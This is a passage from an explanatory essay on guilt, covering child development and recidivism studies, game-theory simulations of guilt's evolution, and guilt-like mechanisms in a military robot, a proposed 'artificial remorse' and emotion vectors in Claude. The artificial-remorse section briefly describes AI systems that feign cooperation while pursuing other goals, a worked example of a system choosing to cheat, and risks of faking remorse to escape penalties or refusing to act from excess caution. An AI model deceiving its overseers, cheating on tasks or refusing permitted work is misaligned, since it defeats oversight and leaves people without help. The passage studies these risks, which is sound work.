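Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello looked for the feeling itself by measuring children's pupils, which widen with emotional arousal. After three-year-olds had accidentally harmed someone, their arousal fell if they repaired the damage themselves, but stayed high if somebody else did. When they had not caused the harm, it made no such difference who repaired it. (The pattern was weaker in two-year-olds.)

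This bears on whether a guilty borrower would be content if an insurer replaced the lens. The three-year-olds apparently would not have been content with someone else's repair, so they seem to have wanted more than the victim's well-being. They may have wanted to get back on good terms with the victim, or to do what they thought was their job. The fall in arousal also fits the relief account, though it does not show that they helped in order to calm down. Wide pupils are not specific to guilt, since a child may stay tense because she still expects to be told off.

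In an experiment with children aged six to ten, those who believed they had upset another child were more likely to share stickers and write a note than those who did not. Pity could explain this, because only the first group thought the other child was upset. Nikolić and Hepach also report a study in which Chinese children aged five or six apologised and helped to repair harm that other members of their group had done. Such cases are hard to explain if people feel guilt only about their own acts. Most of the other research comes from Western countries, and little of it follows the same children for long.

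### Following children as they grow up

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has done more of this work than most researchers. In *Guilt in Young Children*, Kochanska, Gross and colleagues (2002) repeatedly staged mishaps for 106 children, who believed each time that they had damaged something valuable. Repeating the mishaps makes it possible to distinguish a child's usual reaction from a one-off.

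In two later studies, of 57 and 99 children, Kochanska and her colleagues asked whether such reactions predicted disruptive behaviour several years later. They also measured effortful control, the ability to suppress an impulse and do something else instead. A child with good effortful control can wait for a sweet or lower her voice when asked. In one study, mothers rated the children's behaviour at about six. In the other, mothers, fathers and teachers rated it at a little over four and again at about five and a half.

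*Guilt and Effortful Control* (Kochanska, Barry and colleagues, 2009) reports that in both of its studies, children with poor effortful control became more disruptive if they showed little guilt, while effortful control made little difference among children who showed a lot of guilt. Kochanska and her colleagues suggest that guilt-prone children need less deliberate restraint because bad memories of earlier mishaps stop them more or less automatically. This is close to Baumeister's idea that past guilt returns as a brief twinge when a person is tempted again.

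Measuring self-control makes it a less likely explanation for the better behaviour of guilt-prone children. It was important to check because Kochanska and her colleagues had found, in a 1994 study of 171 young children, that those who were better at holding back impulses were also more likely to make amends. A sample of 57 children is small for an effect of this kind, but both studies found it, which is more reassuring than either result alone.

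Temperament and upbringing remain possible causes. *Children's conscience and self-regulation* (2006) draws on three longitudinal studies and traces both moral emotions and moral conduct to a child's fearfulness, her effortful control, her parents' discipline and her relationship with them. Fear of adults might make a child look miserable over a broken toy at two and obey her teacher at six. Malti mentions a finding that children whose faces briefly showed fear later reported more guilt about imagined misdeeds. If fear helps produce guilt, fearfulness may improve behaviour partly through guilt, and removing every effect of fear from the analysis could also remove part of the effect of guilt.

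Upbringing may also affect how much early guilt matters. Kim, Kochanska and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental trajectory from early responses to transgressions to future antisocial behavior*, followed 102 families until the children were eight, and a separate group of low-income families for a shorter time. Children who were less troubled by a mishap later behaved worse, unless they had a secure or responsive early relationship with a parent. Guilt therefore seems to be one of several things that can lead a child to behave well.

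Stuewig, Tangney and colleagues (2015) measured guilt-proneness in schoolchildren of about ten to twelve and interviewed many of them again after they turned eighteen. The more guilt-prone children had used fewer illegal drugs and had less contact with the criminal justice system, even after the researchers controlled for family income, family background and teachers' ratings of the children's aggression. These controls make it less likely that guilt-proneness merely identified children who were already well behaved. However, the researchers did not control for empathy or for parenting that encourages both guilt and good conduct.

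### Going back to jail

In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) measured guilt-proneness in 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived. They interviewed 332 a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend during that year.

The outcome is a strength of the study, since a person who says he would apologise to a friend could still return to jail. Using both interviews and records also helps, because arrest records miss crimes that the police never discover, and former inmates may not mention their crimes to an interviewer. The records cover 94 per cent of the original group, so it matters less that the researchers interviewed only 70 per cent.

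The finding's usefulness depends on the size of the effect. With 446 people, a correlation as weak as about −0.09 is statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences between people. A judge or parole board therefore cannot rely on statistical significance alone to predict what a particular inmate will do.

Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez describe the effect of guilt-proneness as direct, meaning that it does not pass through the intermediate step in their model, the habit of blaming others. Guilt-proneness still need not be the cause, because inmates with more self-control, less of a drug problem or a family waiting for them might be both more guilt-prone and less likely to reoffend.

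Blaming others did help explain the findings on shame. Overall, shame-proneness did not predict reoffending. But ashamed inmates tended to blame other people, and those who did so reoffended more, while shame without this defensiveness seemed to reduce reoffending. Opposite effects like these can cancel out. For example, if each unit of shame increases blaming by 0.5, each unit of blaming increases reoffending by 0.4, and shame also directly reduces reoffending by 0.2, the total effect of shame is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0. People who feel guilty also sometimes blame the victim, so a study that recorded only their overall rate of reoffending might underestimate the effect of guilt when they accept the blame.

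Empathy is an obvious rival to guilt as an explanation for less crime. Tangney's group has examined a path from taking another person's perspective, through empathic concern and guilt-proneness, to less crime. A burglar who can imagine how a burglary affects a family may feel guiltier about his last one, but he may also leave the next house alone because he feels sorry for its owners.

In an earlier German study, Hosser and colleagues asked 1,243 young prisoners how often they had felt guilty in the past week, instead of using scenarios, and then followed them for a median of nearly two years. Prisoners who felt guilty more often at the start of their sentence reoffended less, while those who felt more frequent shame reoffended more. Because the question did not mention repair, the result avoids the circularity of scenario questionnaires. It also shows that answers to a simple question about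 feeling can predict good conduct, at least among people who have recently done something to feel guilty about.

Spice (2013), in *Remorse, Psychopathology, Psychopathic Characteristics, and Recidivism among Adolescent Offenders*, points out several weaknesses in the study by Hosser and colleagues. It measured guilt with a single question, which is not very reliable, and did not ask whether the guilt concerned the crime. A prisoner might have felt guilty about something unrelated, such as missing his mother's birthday. The study controlled for age, type of offence, therapy, intelligence, social background, parents' criminal records and drug addiction, but not for delinquent friends or age at first contact with the law. The prisoners' guilt also faded rapidly in their first weeks in prison. If it affected what they did two years later, it must have done so through something more lasting, such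 as a resolution or a habit, which the study did not measure.

Spice followed 97 offenders aged 12 to 17 who were on probation in British Columbia, using more detailed questionnaires and follow-ups at three and six months. Guilt predicted less reoffending even after he allowed for established risk factors, and it added some predictive value to professional ratings of remorse. Those ratings can be circular, because in one widely used instrument an assessor may treat repeated harmful behaviour as evidence that a young person lacks remorse. A rating based on past offences may well predict future ones, but that is not evidence that remorse prevents them.

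### Guilt-prone people at work

The evidence on misconduct at work comes mostly from surveys. *Guilt Proneness and Moral Character* summarises online studies of adults across the United States. People who scored high on guilt-proneness made fewer unethical business decisions and, as employees, did less to harm their organisations. Such harm includes stealing supplies and taking a day off sick when well.

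Surveys like these don't settle whether guilt itself improves conduct. An employee who wants to think well of herself may overstate her guilt and forget that she took a stapler home. Guilt-prone people also tend to be conscientious, meaning careful, organised and dutiful. *Uncovering the affective core of conscientiousness* reports that guilt is the emotion most closely tied to this trait. A conscientious person may work hard with little need of guilt to motivate her. Good managers may also both hire conscientious people and give them fewer reasons to misbehave.

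Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) avoided some of these problems by observing behaviour in economic games as well as asking people what they intended to do. Across six studies, guilt-proneness predicted trustworthiness better than a variety of other personality measures. They argue that guilt-prone people are trustworthy because they feel responsible for others, and they tested this by both measuring and manipulating the sense of responsibility.

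The manipulation shows the effect of responsibility, though, and that effect may not depend on guilt. A nurse who feels responsible for a patient may check his medicine because it is her job, without imagining how bad she would feel if she forgot, even though she might feel terrible if she did. In that case, her guilt-proneness would be a sign of her sense of responsibility, and she would check the medicine mainly because of that sense of responsibility.

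These findings also concern guilt anticipated before a misdeed, whereas the repair of a broken toy comes after one. *Guilt Proneness and Moral Character* defines guilt-proneness by the expectation of feeling bad about a misdeed, rather than by guilty feelings at any particular moment. A very guilt-prone employee may go for years without feeling guilty at work because she never does anything that would cause it. Her good record would then be evidence that anticipated guilt influences conduct, but it would not show what she learns after doing wrong.

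### A study of lasting change

One guilty episode could plausibly lead to better, worse or unchanged conduct. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* describes research by Conway and Peetz in which people remembered their own immoral acts. They tended to make up for an act by doing something good when they thought of it in specific terms, but to go on acting the same way when they thought of it more abstractly. The borrower who thinks "I left the camera on the edge of the table" may therefore be more helpful that afternoon than one who thinks "I'm careless with other people's things". But this brief helpfulness could relieve her guilt without changing her habits.

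To find out, an experimenter could randomly assign people to three groups. In two groups, participants would seem to damage someone's laptop through carelessness, and only one of these groups would have a chance to make amends. In the third, participants would watch another person cause the same damage. The experimenter would measure guilt before anyone could make amends. Six months later, somebody with no apparent connection to the experiment would ask each participant to look after a fragile object.

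If guilt prompts only a single act of repair, participants who made amends should be no more careful six months later than those who only watched. Those who caused the damage but had no chance to make amends might still be more careful, because they felt they had something to make up for. If guilt changes conduct, both groups that caused the damage should be more careful than the one that watched. The comparison with those who watched is essential because anyone who sees a laptop slide off a table may learn to keep laptops away from the edge.

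A difference between the groups could still come from embarrassment or fear of blame, so the experimenter would also need to relieve some participants' guilt soon after the accident while making sure they still believed it was their fault. If they later behaved as carelessly as people who had only watched, the feeling of guilt probably mattered for the lesson. To test whether people stay careful because they anticipate guilt, she could give some participants the harmless pill from Manucia's experiment just before the second task. If they believed that nothing could change their mood for an hour, the prospect of guilt should no longer make them careful. A different kind of second task, such as deciding whether to return excess change, would show whether participants had become more considerate or only more careful with laptops.

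Such a study would have to be large. Suppose half of those who had only watched are careless the second time, compared with 40 per cent of those who had caused the damage. The experimenter would need about 385 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If she could find only 70 per cent of them again, which is about the proportion interviewed in the jail study, she would have to start with 550 in each. She would also have to let hundreds of people believe for months that they had broken a stranger's laptop, or tell them the truth and risk spoiling the second half of the experiment.

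No published study seems to have followed a guilty episode through all these steps. In the children's experiments, the experimenters decided who caused the harm, but they recorded only the minutes that followed. Jail studies follow people for long enough, but the inmates already differ in guilt when the studies begin. RISE, an Australian project, compared ordinary court hearings with conferences at which young offenders met those affected by their crimes. Offenders reported more shame and guilt after conferences, and those who reported more of these feelings expected to offend less. This finding concerns only what they expected to do, and the measure did not separate guilt from shame. Tangney's group has found signs that programmes in jail can strengthen guilt, and has planned to test whether this reduces reoffending. If inmates were randomly assigned to such a programme, the test could show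 whether making people more guilt-prone keeps them out of jail, although the programme may also reduce reoffending by teaching them to control their tempers or helping them find work.

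## Simulated populations of agents with guilt

A computer can follow a thousand simple agents through a million rounds of wrongdoing and imitation, far longer than anyone could follow real people. The agents feel nothing and have at most functional guilt, a state that has some of guilt's causes and effects, whether or not it is felt. The programmer decides which causes and effects to include.

Researchers mostly use simulated populations of agents with guilt to study how guilt could have evolved. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) take up a puzzle from the philosophers Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey. Guilty people readily accept punishment and even punish themselves, and guilt-prone people behave well even when they don't expect to be caught. People without guilt would avoid these disadvantages, so it is not obvious why they didn't do better than everyone else.

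### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two neighbours can each do the other a favour every week. A favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 4 to the receiver. Game theorists call doing the favour cooperating and withholding it defecting. In a single week, a neighbour gets:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 |

This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, yet two defectors get nothing and two cooperators get 3 each. When the same pair play for many weeks, cooperating can leave a player better off, because each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

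Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread through a population. A strategy is a fixed rule for playing the game, and the agents don't reason about whether it is a good one. Every so often, an agent compares its own average payoff, *A*, with the average payoff of another agent, *B*, and may copy the other agent's strategy. The probability that it does so is

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*B* − *A*)))

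where exp(*x*) is the number *e* raised to the power *x*, and *β* measures how much payoffs matter. With *β* at 1, an agent copies an equally successful one half the time, and copies one that earns 1 more per round 73 per cent of the time. Agents also occasionally switch strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

### A counter and a threshold

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a threshold and a guilt level, which starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it counts as wrong. Once the guilt level reaches the threshold, the agent can lower it at a guilt cost of *γ* per point.

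The payoff a guilty agent gives up represents an apology or self-punishment, and its partner gains nothing from either, except perhaps a sign that the agent is sorry. The agent is therefore more like someone who breaks a borrowed lens and cancels her holiday instead of paying for it.

Pereira and colleagues concentrate on agents that feel guilty after a single defection (a threshold of zero) and agents that never feel guilty (an infinite threshold). They found similar results with thresholds in between.

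*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) places six strategies in the same population. In the table, a "reformer" is an agent that changes its conduct after feeling guilty. Guilt is "social" if it depends on what the partner feels and "simple" if it does not.

| Strategy | What it does | When it feels guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | Always cooperates | Never |
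| Plain defector | Always defects | Never |
| Simple guilty defector | Always defects | Whenever it defects |
| Simple reformer | Defects once, then cooperates | After defecting |
| Social guilty defector | Always defects | After defecting, if the partner cooperated or feels guilty too |
| Social reformer | Defects, then cooperates if it felt guilty | After defecting, if the partner cooperated or feels guilty too |

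In a ten-round game with the payoffs above and a guilt cost of 1, two simple reformers both defect in the first round and get 0. Each then loses 1 to relieve its guilt, and they cooperate for the remaining nine rounds, getting 3 a round. Each ends with 0 − 1 + 27 = 26.

A simple reformer that meets a plain defector also gets 0 in the first round and loses 1 to guilt. It then cooperates for nine rounds with a partner that never does, loses another 9, and finishes on −10. The defector gains 4 in each of those nine rounds and finishes on 36. These totals match Pereira and colleagues' payoff matrix, which gives averages per round of 2.6, −1 and 3.6.

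If each agent meets as many reformers as defectors, the reformers average 8 per game and the defectors 18. The difference is 1 per round, so a reformer that compares itself with a defector has a 73 per cent chance of copying it. As defectors become more common, reformers do even worse. Changing the guilt cost doesn't help, because even at zero a simple reformer would get only −9 against a defector.

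### Guilt that depends on the partner

Pereira and colleagues then made an agent's guilt depend on whether its partner shows guilt. A social reformer that meets a plain defector sees no sign of guilt, feels none itself and keeps defecting, so both get 0. Two social reformers still get 26 each. In a population split equally between the two types, reformers average 13 and defectors 0, so the reformers spread.

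By the formula in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, by Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, social reformers in this example can compete successfully with both kinds of defector only if the guilt cost is between 1 and 27. Above 27, relieving guilt once costs an agent more than it gains from nine rounds of cooperation.

The lower limit comes from guilty defectors, which feel guilty but keep defecting. A guilty defector playing a reformer receives 36 in favours and feels guilty ten times. If guilt subtracts 0.5 each time, the guilty defector ends up with 31, while a reformer playing another reformer gets 26.5. If guilt subtracts 2, the guilty defector gets only 16 and the reformer 25. At exactly 1, both get 26. Guilt therefore has to subtract at least as much as doing a favour does, or guilty defectors will do better than reformers.

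Watching a partner for signs of guilt takes effort, so Cimpeanu and colleagues subtract a social cost from the payoffs of social agents. The cost applies once when a social reformer meets another reformer, but in every round against a plain defector. With a cost of 0.1, the social reformer's total falls from 26 to 25.9 against another reformer and from 0 to −1 against a defector. (The printed matrix also subtracts this cost from simple reformers, apparently by mistake, since simple guilt has no social cost according to the text.)

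This small cost is enough to make the population unstable. In an earlier version of the study, *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), Cimpeanu and colleagues describe a cycle. Among social reformers, a simple reformer does slightly better because it avoids the social cost, so simple reformers spread. Plain defectors then exploit them. Once defectors are common, social reformers can return.

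Plain cooperators can also allow defectors to spread. When guilt and the social cost together exceed 1, a reformer loses more than it gains from its opening defection against a cooperator. Agents that never defect then tend to replace the reformers, but these agents have no defence against a plain defector, which takes 40 from each of them over ten rounds. Accordingly, in simulations where any agent could meet any other, social guilt was most common when the guilt cost was close to the cost of a favour, and simple guilt did not spread at all.

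Social guilt differs from human guilt. A social reformer feels no guilt about harming a partner that harmed it first and isn't sorry for doing so. Pereira and colleagues think this is common sense and give war as an example. But people can feel guilty about hitting back, and the drivers who killed someone in a blameless accident felt guilty regardless of what the other person felt.

The rule also doesn't determine what happens when two social reformers meet. Both defect in the first round, and each should feel guilty only if the other does. The rule therefore allows two outcomes: both feel guilty and get 26, or neither feels guilty and both get 0. Cimpeanu and colleagues assume the first. Anyone programming two such agents would need to add a way to settle the outcome, such as letting an agent show guilt without waiting for its partner.

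### How neighbours protect simple guilt

In the simulations described so far, a defector could exploit everybody. Real people deal mostly with a few friends, colleagues and neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each could play with and copy only the four agents next to it. They also simulated networks of 1,000 agents with an average of four connections each, in which a few agents, called hubs, had far more connections than the rest.

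A straight border between a block of simple reformers and a block of plain defectors shows how a grid protects the reformers. A reformer on the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours, so it gets 3 × 26 − 10 = 68. The defector facing it has one reformer and three defectors as neighbours and gets 36, so the defector is the one likely to switch.

The protection is incomplete. A lone defector in the middle of a block of reformers exploits four neighbours and gets 4 × 36 = 144, while each of those neighbours gets 68, so defection will spread for a while. As it spreads, defectors increasingly have other defectors as neighbours and run out of agents to exploit.

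The simulation results fit this reasoning. On the grid, some simple reformers survived when social guilt had a noticeable extra cost and the guilt cost was moderate. Simple reformers did best on the networks with hubs, where they became fairly common when a favour was worth 4. Social guilt also persisted at higher costs on the grid. When a favour was worth 2 and the social cost was at most 0.1, social reformers dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8.

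However, much of this success has little to do with guilt. Plain cooperators can also protect themselves by forming blocks, and when a favour was worth 4 they often became the most common agents on the grid. High cooperation in a network is therefore poor evidence that guilt produced it. Measuring how much guilt adds requires comparing the population with an otherwise identical one without the guilty strategies.

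### When an apology is worth its cost

Agents in the threshold model do wrong on purpose, but other researchers start with agents who do wrong by accident. In *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016), Cailin O'Connor identified three ways guilt might benefit the person who has it. She and Rosenstock later summarised them.

Two of the three benefits depend on anticipated guilt. Someone who expects to feel guilty about cheating may avoid it, and so escape punishment. Anticipated guilt may also keep people committed to a joint project that succeeds only if everyone stays. In the standard example, two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the other gets nothing. The third benefit comes from felt guilt, which may lead people to apologise after a mistake and so save a relationship.

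A relationship might need rescuing when one player defects by mistake. Under a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger, a player cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for ever. This deals well with cheats, but a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. If each of two such players defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, about a third of pairs will have stopped cooperating within 20 rounds.

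Rosenstock and O'Connor added a guilt-prone strategy, which plays the grim trigger but apologises when it has defected and forgives partners that apologise. Fakers, which always defect and always apologise, can exploit this forgiveness. The population also contained plain cooperators, plain defectors and, in some simulations, ordinary grim triggers. Two cooperating players get 2 each per round and two defecting players get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

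Requiring a sacrifice for an apology can discourage fakers even if the sacrifice is the same for everyone. A borrower who hopes to share cameras with her friend for years gains a lot by being forgiven, while one who will break the next camera too gains only one more loan before she has to apologise again.

A simplified calculation that ignores accidents shows how large the penalty for apologising must be to deter faking. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds on average. Two guilt-prone players score about 40 points each. A faker whose apologies always work scores 3 points per round, or about 60 in total, but has to apologise about 20 times. The faker therefore does better than the guilt-prone players unless each apology loses them at least 1 point.

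If each fake apology has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the faker averages only about 34, even when apologising carries no penalty. Fairly good detection of insincerity can therefore serve the same purpose as a penalty for apologising.

Rosenstock and O'Connor looked at both factors together. They first asked when a population of guilt-prone players could resist a few newcomers with another strategy. This was easier when players interacted for longer, when apologies were harder to fake and, if some players faked apologies, when apologizing reduced a player's payoff more. A population of plain defectors could always resist newcomers too, so guilt might be stable once established but still be unlikely to get started.

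They therefore ran 10,000 simulations for each set of conditions, each starting from a random mixture of strategies, and counted how many ended with everyone guilt-prone. This happened most often with an apology cost of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95 per cent of the time, and with a cost of 0.2 when they worked 90 per cent of the time. When fake apologies worked less often than that, any apology cost made a fully guilt-prone population less likely. Populations became fully guilt-prone even more often if insincere apologies cost more than sincere ones, for instance because victims demand more from people who don't seem sorry.

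The usefulness of an apology that requires a sacrifice therefore depends on how well people read each other. Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that guilt is easier to fake than emotions with a distinctive facial expression. Such sacrifices may have mattered for human guilt for this reason, although the simulations don't show how large they were in early human groups.

Apology is also only one way to deal with accidental defections. A player can avoid many pointless feuds without guilt, either by waiting for two defections before retaliating or by sometimes overlooking one. Rosenstock and O'Connor reply that giraffes didn't have to evolve long necks in order to eat. We know that people feel guilt, they argue, so it is enough to find conditions in which guilt would have helped them. This is reasonable for an argument about evolution, but the success of the guilt-prone strategy then doesn't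 show that guilt was the reason people began to apologise.

### Harmful guilt and empathy

Deem and Ramsey object that evolutionary accounts which treat guilt as an aid to cooperation give too little attention to the harm it can do. In the threshold model, guilt does harm by lowering an agent's payoff by *γ*, and this loss always relieves the guilt. Guilt in people may not be relieved so reliably, and Strauss's lasted for decades.

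Suppose the model is changed so that a social reformer loses *γ* in all ten rounds because its guilt keeps coming back, although it defected only once. Two such agents would get 27 − 10*γ* each, so they would do better than two defectors only if *γ* is below 2.7. The limit was 27 when each agent lost *γ* only once. If *γ* is 3, each would now end up with −3. If lasting guilt was common among our ancestors, a much larger benefit would be needed to explain how it evolved, or it may have been an unfortunate by-product of a usually helpful emotion.

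Ramsey and Deem return to the puzzle in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* (2022), arguing that empathy had an important part in the evolution of guilt. A person who shares some of her victim's distress has a reason to feel bad about causing it and some idea of what would help. An agent with social guilt gives up some of its payoff to find out whether its partner feels guilty, but it doesn't find out how much the partner has suffered. A defection that ruined its victim would raise the agent's guilt by the same single point as one that barely harmed the victim.

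The simulations can still show that some forms of guilt would survive in some conditions, but the objection limits what they explain. Guilt that always ends after payment and is unaffected by the victim's suffering is much simpler than the emotion whose evolution Deem and Ramsey want to understand.

### The steps that the programmer supplies

The table compares the two models with the seven steps that a process model has to cover.

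| Step | Threshold model | Apology model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A deliberate defection | An accidental defection |
| Appraisal | Each wrong counts as one point; social agents excuse wrongs against unrepentant defectors | None |
| Feeling | A number goes up | Nothing represents it |
| Motive | None | None |
| Choice of action | The strategy fixes it | The strategy fixes it |
| End of the feeling | Paying the cost lowers the number | There is no feeling to end |
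| Lasting change | A reformer cooperates for the rest of the game | None; mistakes remain as frequent as before |

The most important assumption is that guilt makes some agents start to cooperate. A reformer and a guilty defector can have the same guilt level and take the same penalty, but only the reformer starts to cooperate, because the programmer gave them different rules. The simulation can show which rule spreads, but not how feeling guilty would lead anyone to follow the reformer's rule.

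The size of the guilt cost doesn't affect how an individual agent behaves. A reformer changes its behaviour just as reliably when guilt takes 0.01 off its payoff as when it takes off 20. The deduction affects only how many other agents copy it. In models of guilt aversion, by contrast, a player weighs guilt against money before choosing. Reformers always defect in the first round, so the threshold model does not test the old idea that the prospect of guilt prevents wrongdoing.

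Assuming a perfect switch to cooperation also overstates the benefit of guilt, because people who feel guilty may still lapse. Suppose two simple reformers each cooperate in only half of the nine remaining rounds, at random, and incur the guilt penalty whenever they defect. Each would average 8 instead of 26. They would still do better than under mutual defection, but by much less. Only experiments with people can show which figure is more realistic.

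Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge such limits, writing that their framework has "no resource here for representing the emotional state of an actor". They also assume that the players who apologise are the same ones who forgive. They justify drawing conclusions about guilt by arguing that if a kind of behaviour is advantageous in some environment, and guilt causes that behaviour in people, then evolution should favour guilt there. The simulation supports the first premise, but evidence that guilt causes the behaviour has to come from psychology.

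These models can therefore explain how guilt might persist despite its disadvantages, but they explain very little about how it works in a person. For example, a borrower who defected once, gave up 1 point and cooperated nine times, with a partner who did the same, would score 26 whatever her motive.

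## Guilt-like mechanisms in robots and language models

In the threshold model, the programmer decided what each simulated agent would do when its guilt level rose. Anyone programming guilt into a working machine must make the same decision, and must also decide how much guilt a given harm produces and when the guilt ends. Roboticists have done this for a military robot. Nobody programmed guilt into language models, the programs behind chatbots, but they learn from human writing and often apologise.

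### A robot that loses its weapons

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that uses a guilt value to change how a robot behaves. Its examples come from the battlefield, but Arkin and Ulam thought the method could also work in elder care. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains the design in detail.

Before the robot fires, a separate program called the ethical governor checks the attack against the laws of war and estimates the harm to civilians and their property. After the attack, the adaptor compares this estimate with the damage that the robot's sensors and soldiers on the ground report. If the damage is worse than the estimate by more than a set margin, the guilt value rises. It also rises when an operator criticises the robot. The increase is

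guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

where *β* measures how bad the incident was, *θ* is the robot's guilt threshold, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. In the test scenarios, each civilian death adds 1 to *β*. Each step by which civilian casualties exceed the permitted level adds 50, and each step of excess damage to buildings adds 25. Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily, to show how the system works.

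In one simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb, expecting no harm to civilians. Two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The adaptor treats both results as misjudgements of one step. With *a* at 0.75 and *θ* at zero, it calculates

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The helicopter's guilt value exceeds the limit for bombs, the most destructive weapons on board, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and kills more civilians. Its guilt value reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, but the helicopter can still fly reconnaissance. The value cannot fall during the mission, although an operator can override the restriction.

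Nearly all of the 57.75 points come from the robot's misjudgement, and the two deaths contribute only 1.5. If the robot had predicted the damage correctly, the comparison would have added no guilt, whereas people often feel guilty about harm they foresaw or even intended. Arkin and colleagues deliberately limit guilt to unintended effects and leave foreseen harm to the governor. The score also depends on the mission's importance, so the same bombing would produce 77 points on a minor mission and 38.5 on a vital one.

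The formula comes from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck that predicts how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation, but Arkin and colleagues use it to set the amount of guilt. The rule that guilt disables weapons is their own, and they acknowledge that "little is known from a process perspective about how guilt produces ethical behavior". Their rule resembles the first half of the dynamic model, in which guilty people withdraw, but leaves out the second half, in which they make amends.

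*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that such software acts only after an atrocity, because guilt works that way. This is a fair criticism of the adaptor but not of guilt, because people also hold back when they expect to feel guilty. In Arkin's robot, the governor prevents attacks by applying rules. To anticipate guilt as well, the robot would need an estimate of how wrong its forecasts tend to be, because only damage beyond the forecast triggers its guilt.

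### Artificial remorse

A 2025 proposal for "artificial remorse" focuses more on what a machine learns from doing wrong. It mainly targets deception by AI systems that pretend to cooperate while pursuing other goals. After acting, the system would compare what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently, and score each outcome by how well it served people. If the actual outcome scored lower, the system would add the difference to a stored signal that makes similar acts less attractive in future. The system could also admit its mistake and explain how it would correct it.

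The proposal is a sketch without experiments or formulas, but a simple invented version shows how it could work. Suppose the system chooses the option with the highest value of

*V* − *R* × *h*

where *V* is how useful the option is for the task, *h* is the harm the system expects it to do, and *R* is the stored remorse. Cheating has a *V* of 10 and an *h* of 4, while honest work has a *V* of 7 and does no harm. When *R* is 0.5, cheating is worth 8 and the system cheats. If the resulting harm raises *R* to 1, cheating is worth only 6, and the system does honest work next time.

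Comparing outcomes could also make a blameless system remorseful. The truck driver who killed a child would have avoided the accident by taking another road, so the actual outcome would rate far worse than the alternative. A designer could prevent this by counting only alternatives that looked better at the time. The machine would then not react to accidents with guilt, as many people do, and that might be an improvement.

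Both designs copy the event that causes guilt and a rough appraisal of it, and replace the feeling with a number. Neither includes a wish to help the victim, and in both the designers invented the link between guilt and conduct. The designs differ most in the last step, lasting change in behaviour. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they had not built it. Lasting change is the main purpose of the remorse proposal, but it has no definite rule for when remorse should fade. It does include warnings that a system might fake remorse to escape penalties, or become so averse to causing harm that it refuses to act.

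A machine can also behave better without any guilt value. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built an "artificial conscience" for programs that play text adventure games. A language model trained on moral judgements identifies actions that seem wrong, and this makes the player program less likely to choose them. Programs with the conscience behaved less immorally and did about as well in the games as those without it. The conscience checks each action before the program takes it, so it needs no record of past wrongs. Good behaviour alone therefore does not show that a machine has functional guilt.

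### The "guilty" vector in Claude

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of mostly human writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks that representing emotions helps language models do this. Its summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), points out that a character consumed by guilt chooses differently from one who feels vindicated. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and in that role the model may draw on what it has learned about people.

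Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model reads or writes, each piece of text produces a pattern of internal activity, which researchers can record as a long list of numbers called a vector. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and calculated

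guilty vector = average activity for guilty stories − average activity across all the emotions

For example, if the first two numbers average 5 and 3 for guilty stories and 5 and 1 across all emotions, the guilty vector begins with 0 and 2. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text.

When checking the vectors, the researchers presented twelve emotions in detail, including "guilty". The guilty vector made the model more likely to produce the words "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The researchers also wrote twelve messages that each suggested an emotion without naming it. In the one for guilt, the sender had gone to a party instead of calling their mother on her birthday. Just before Claude replied, the messages generally matched the vectors for the emotions they were meant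 to suggest.

These checks show that the vector responds to guilt in a text. But the person who forgot the birthday was the user, so the result does not show that Claude represents itself as guilty. The vector also boosts the word "shame", so it may not separate guilt from shame. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, without keeping a lasting record of anyone's emotional state. The model can use earlier text, so it could still take account of something it did wrong. But the vector does not behave like human guilt, which can persist while a person is busy with something else.

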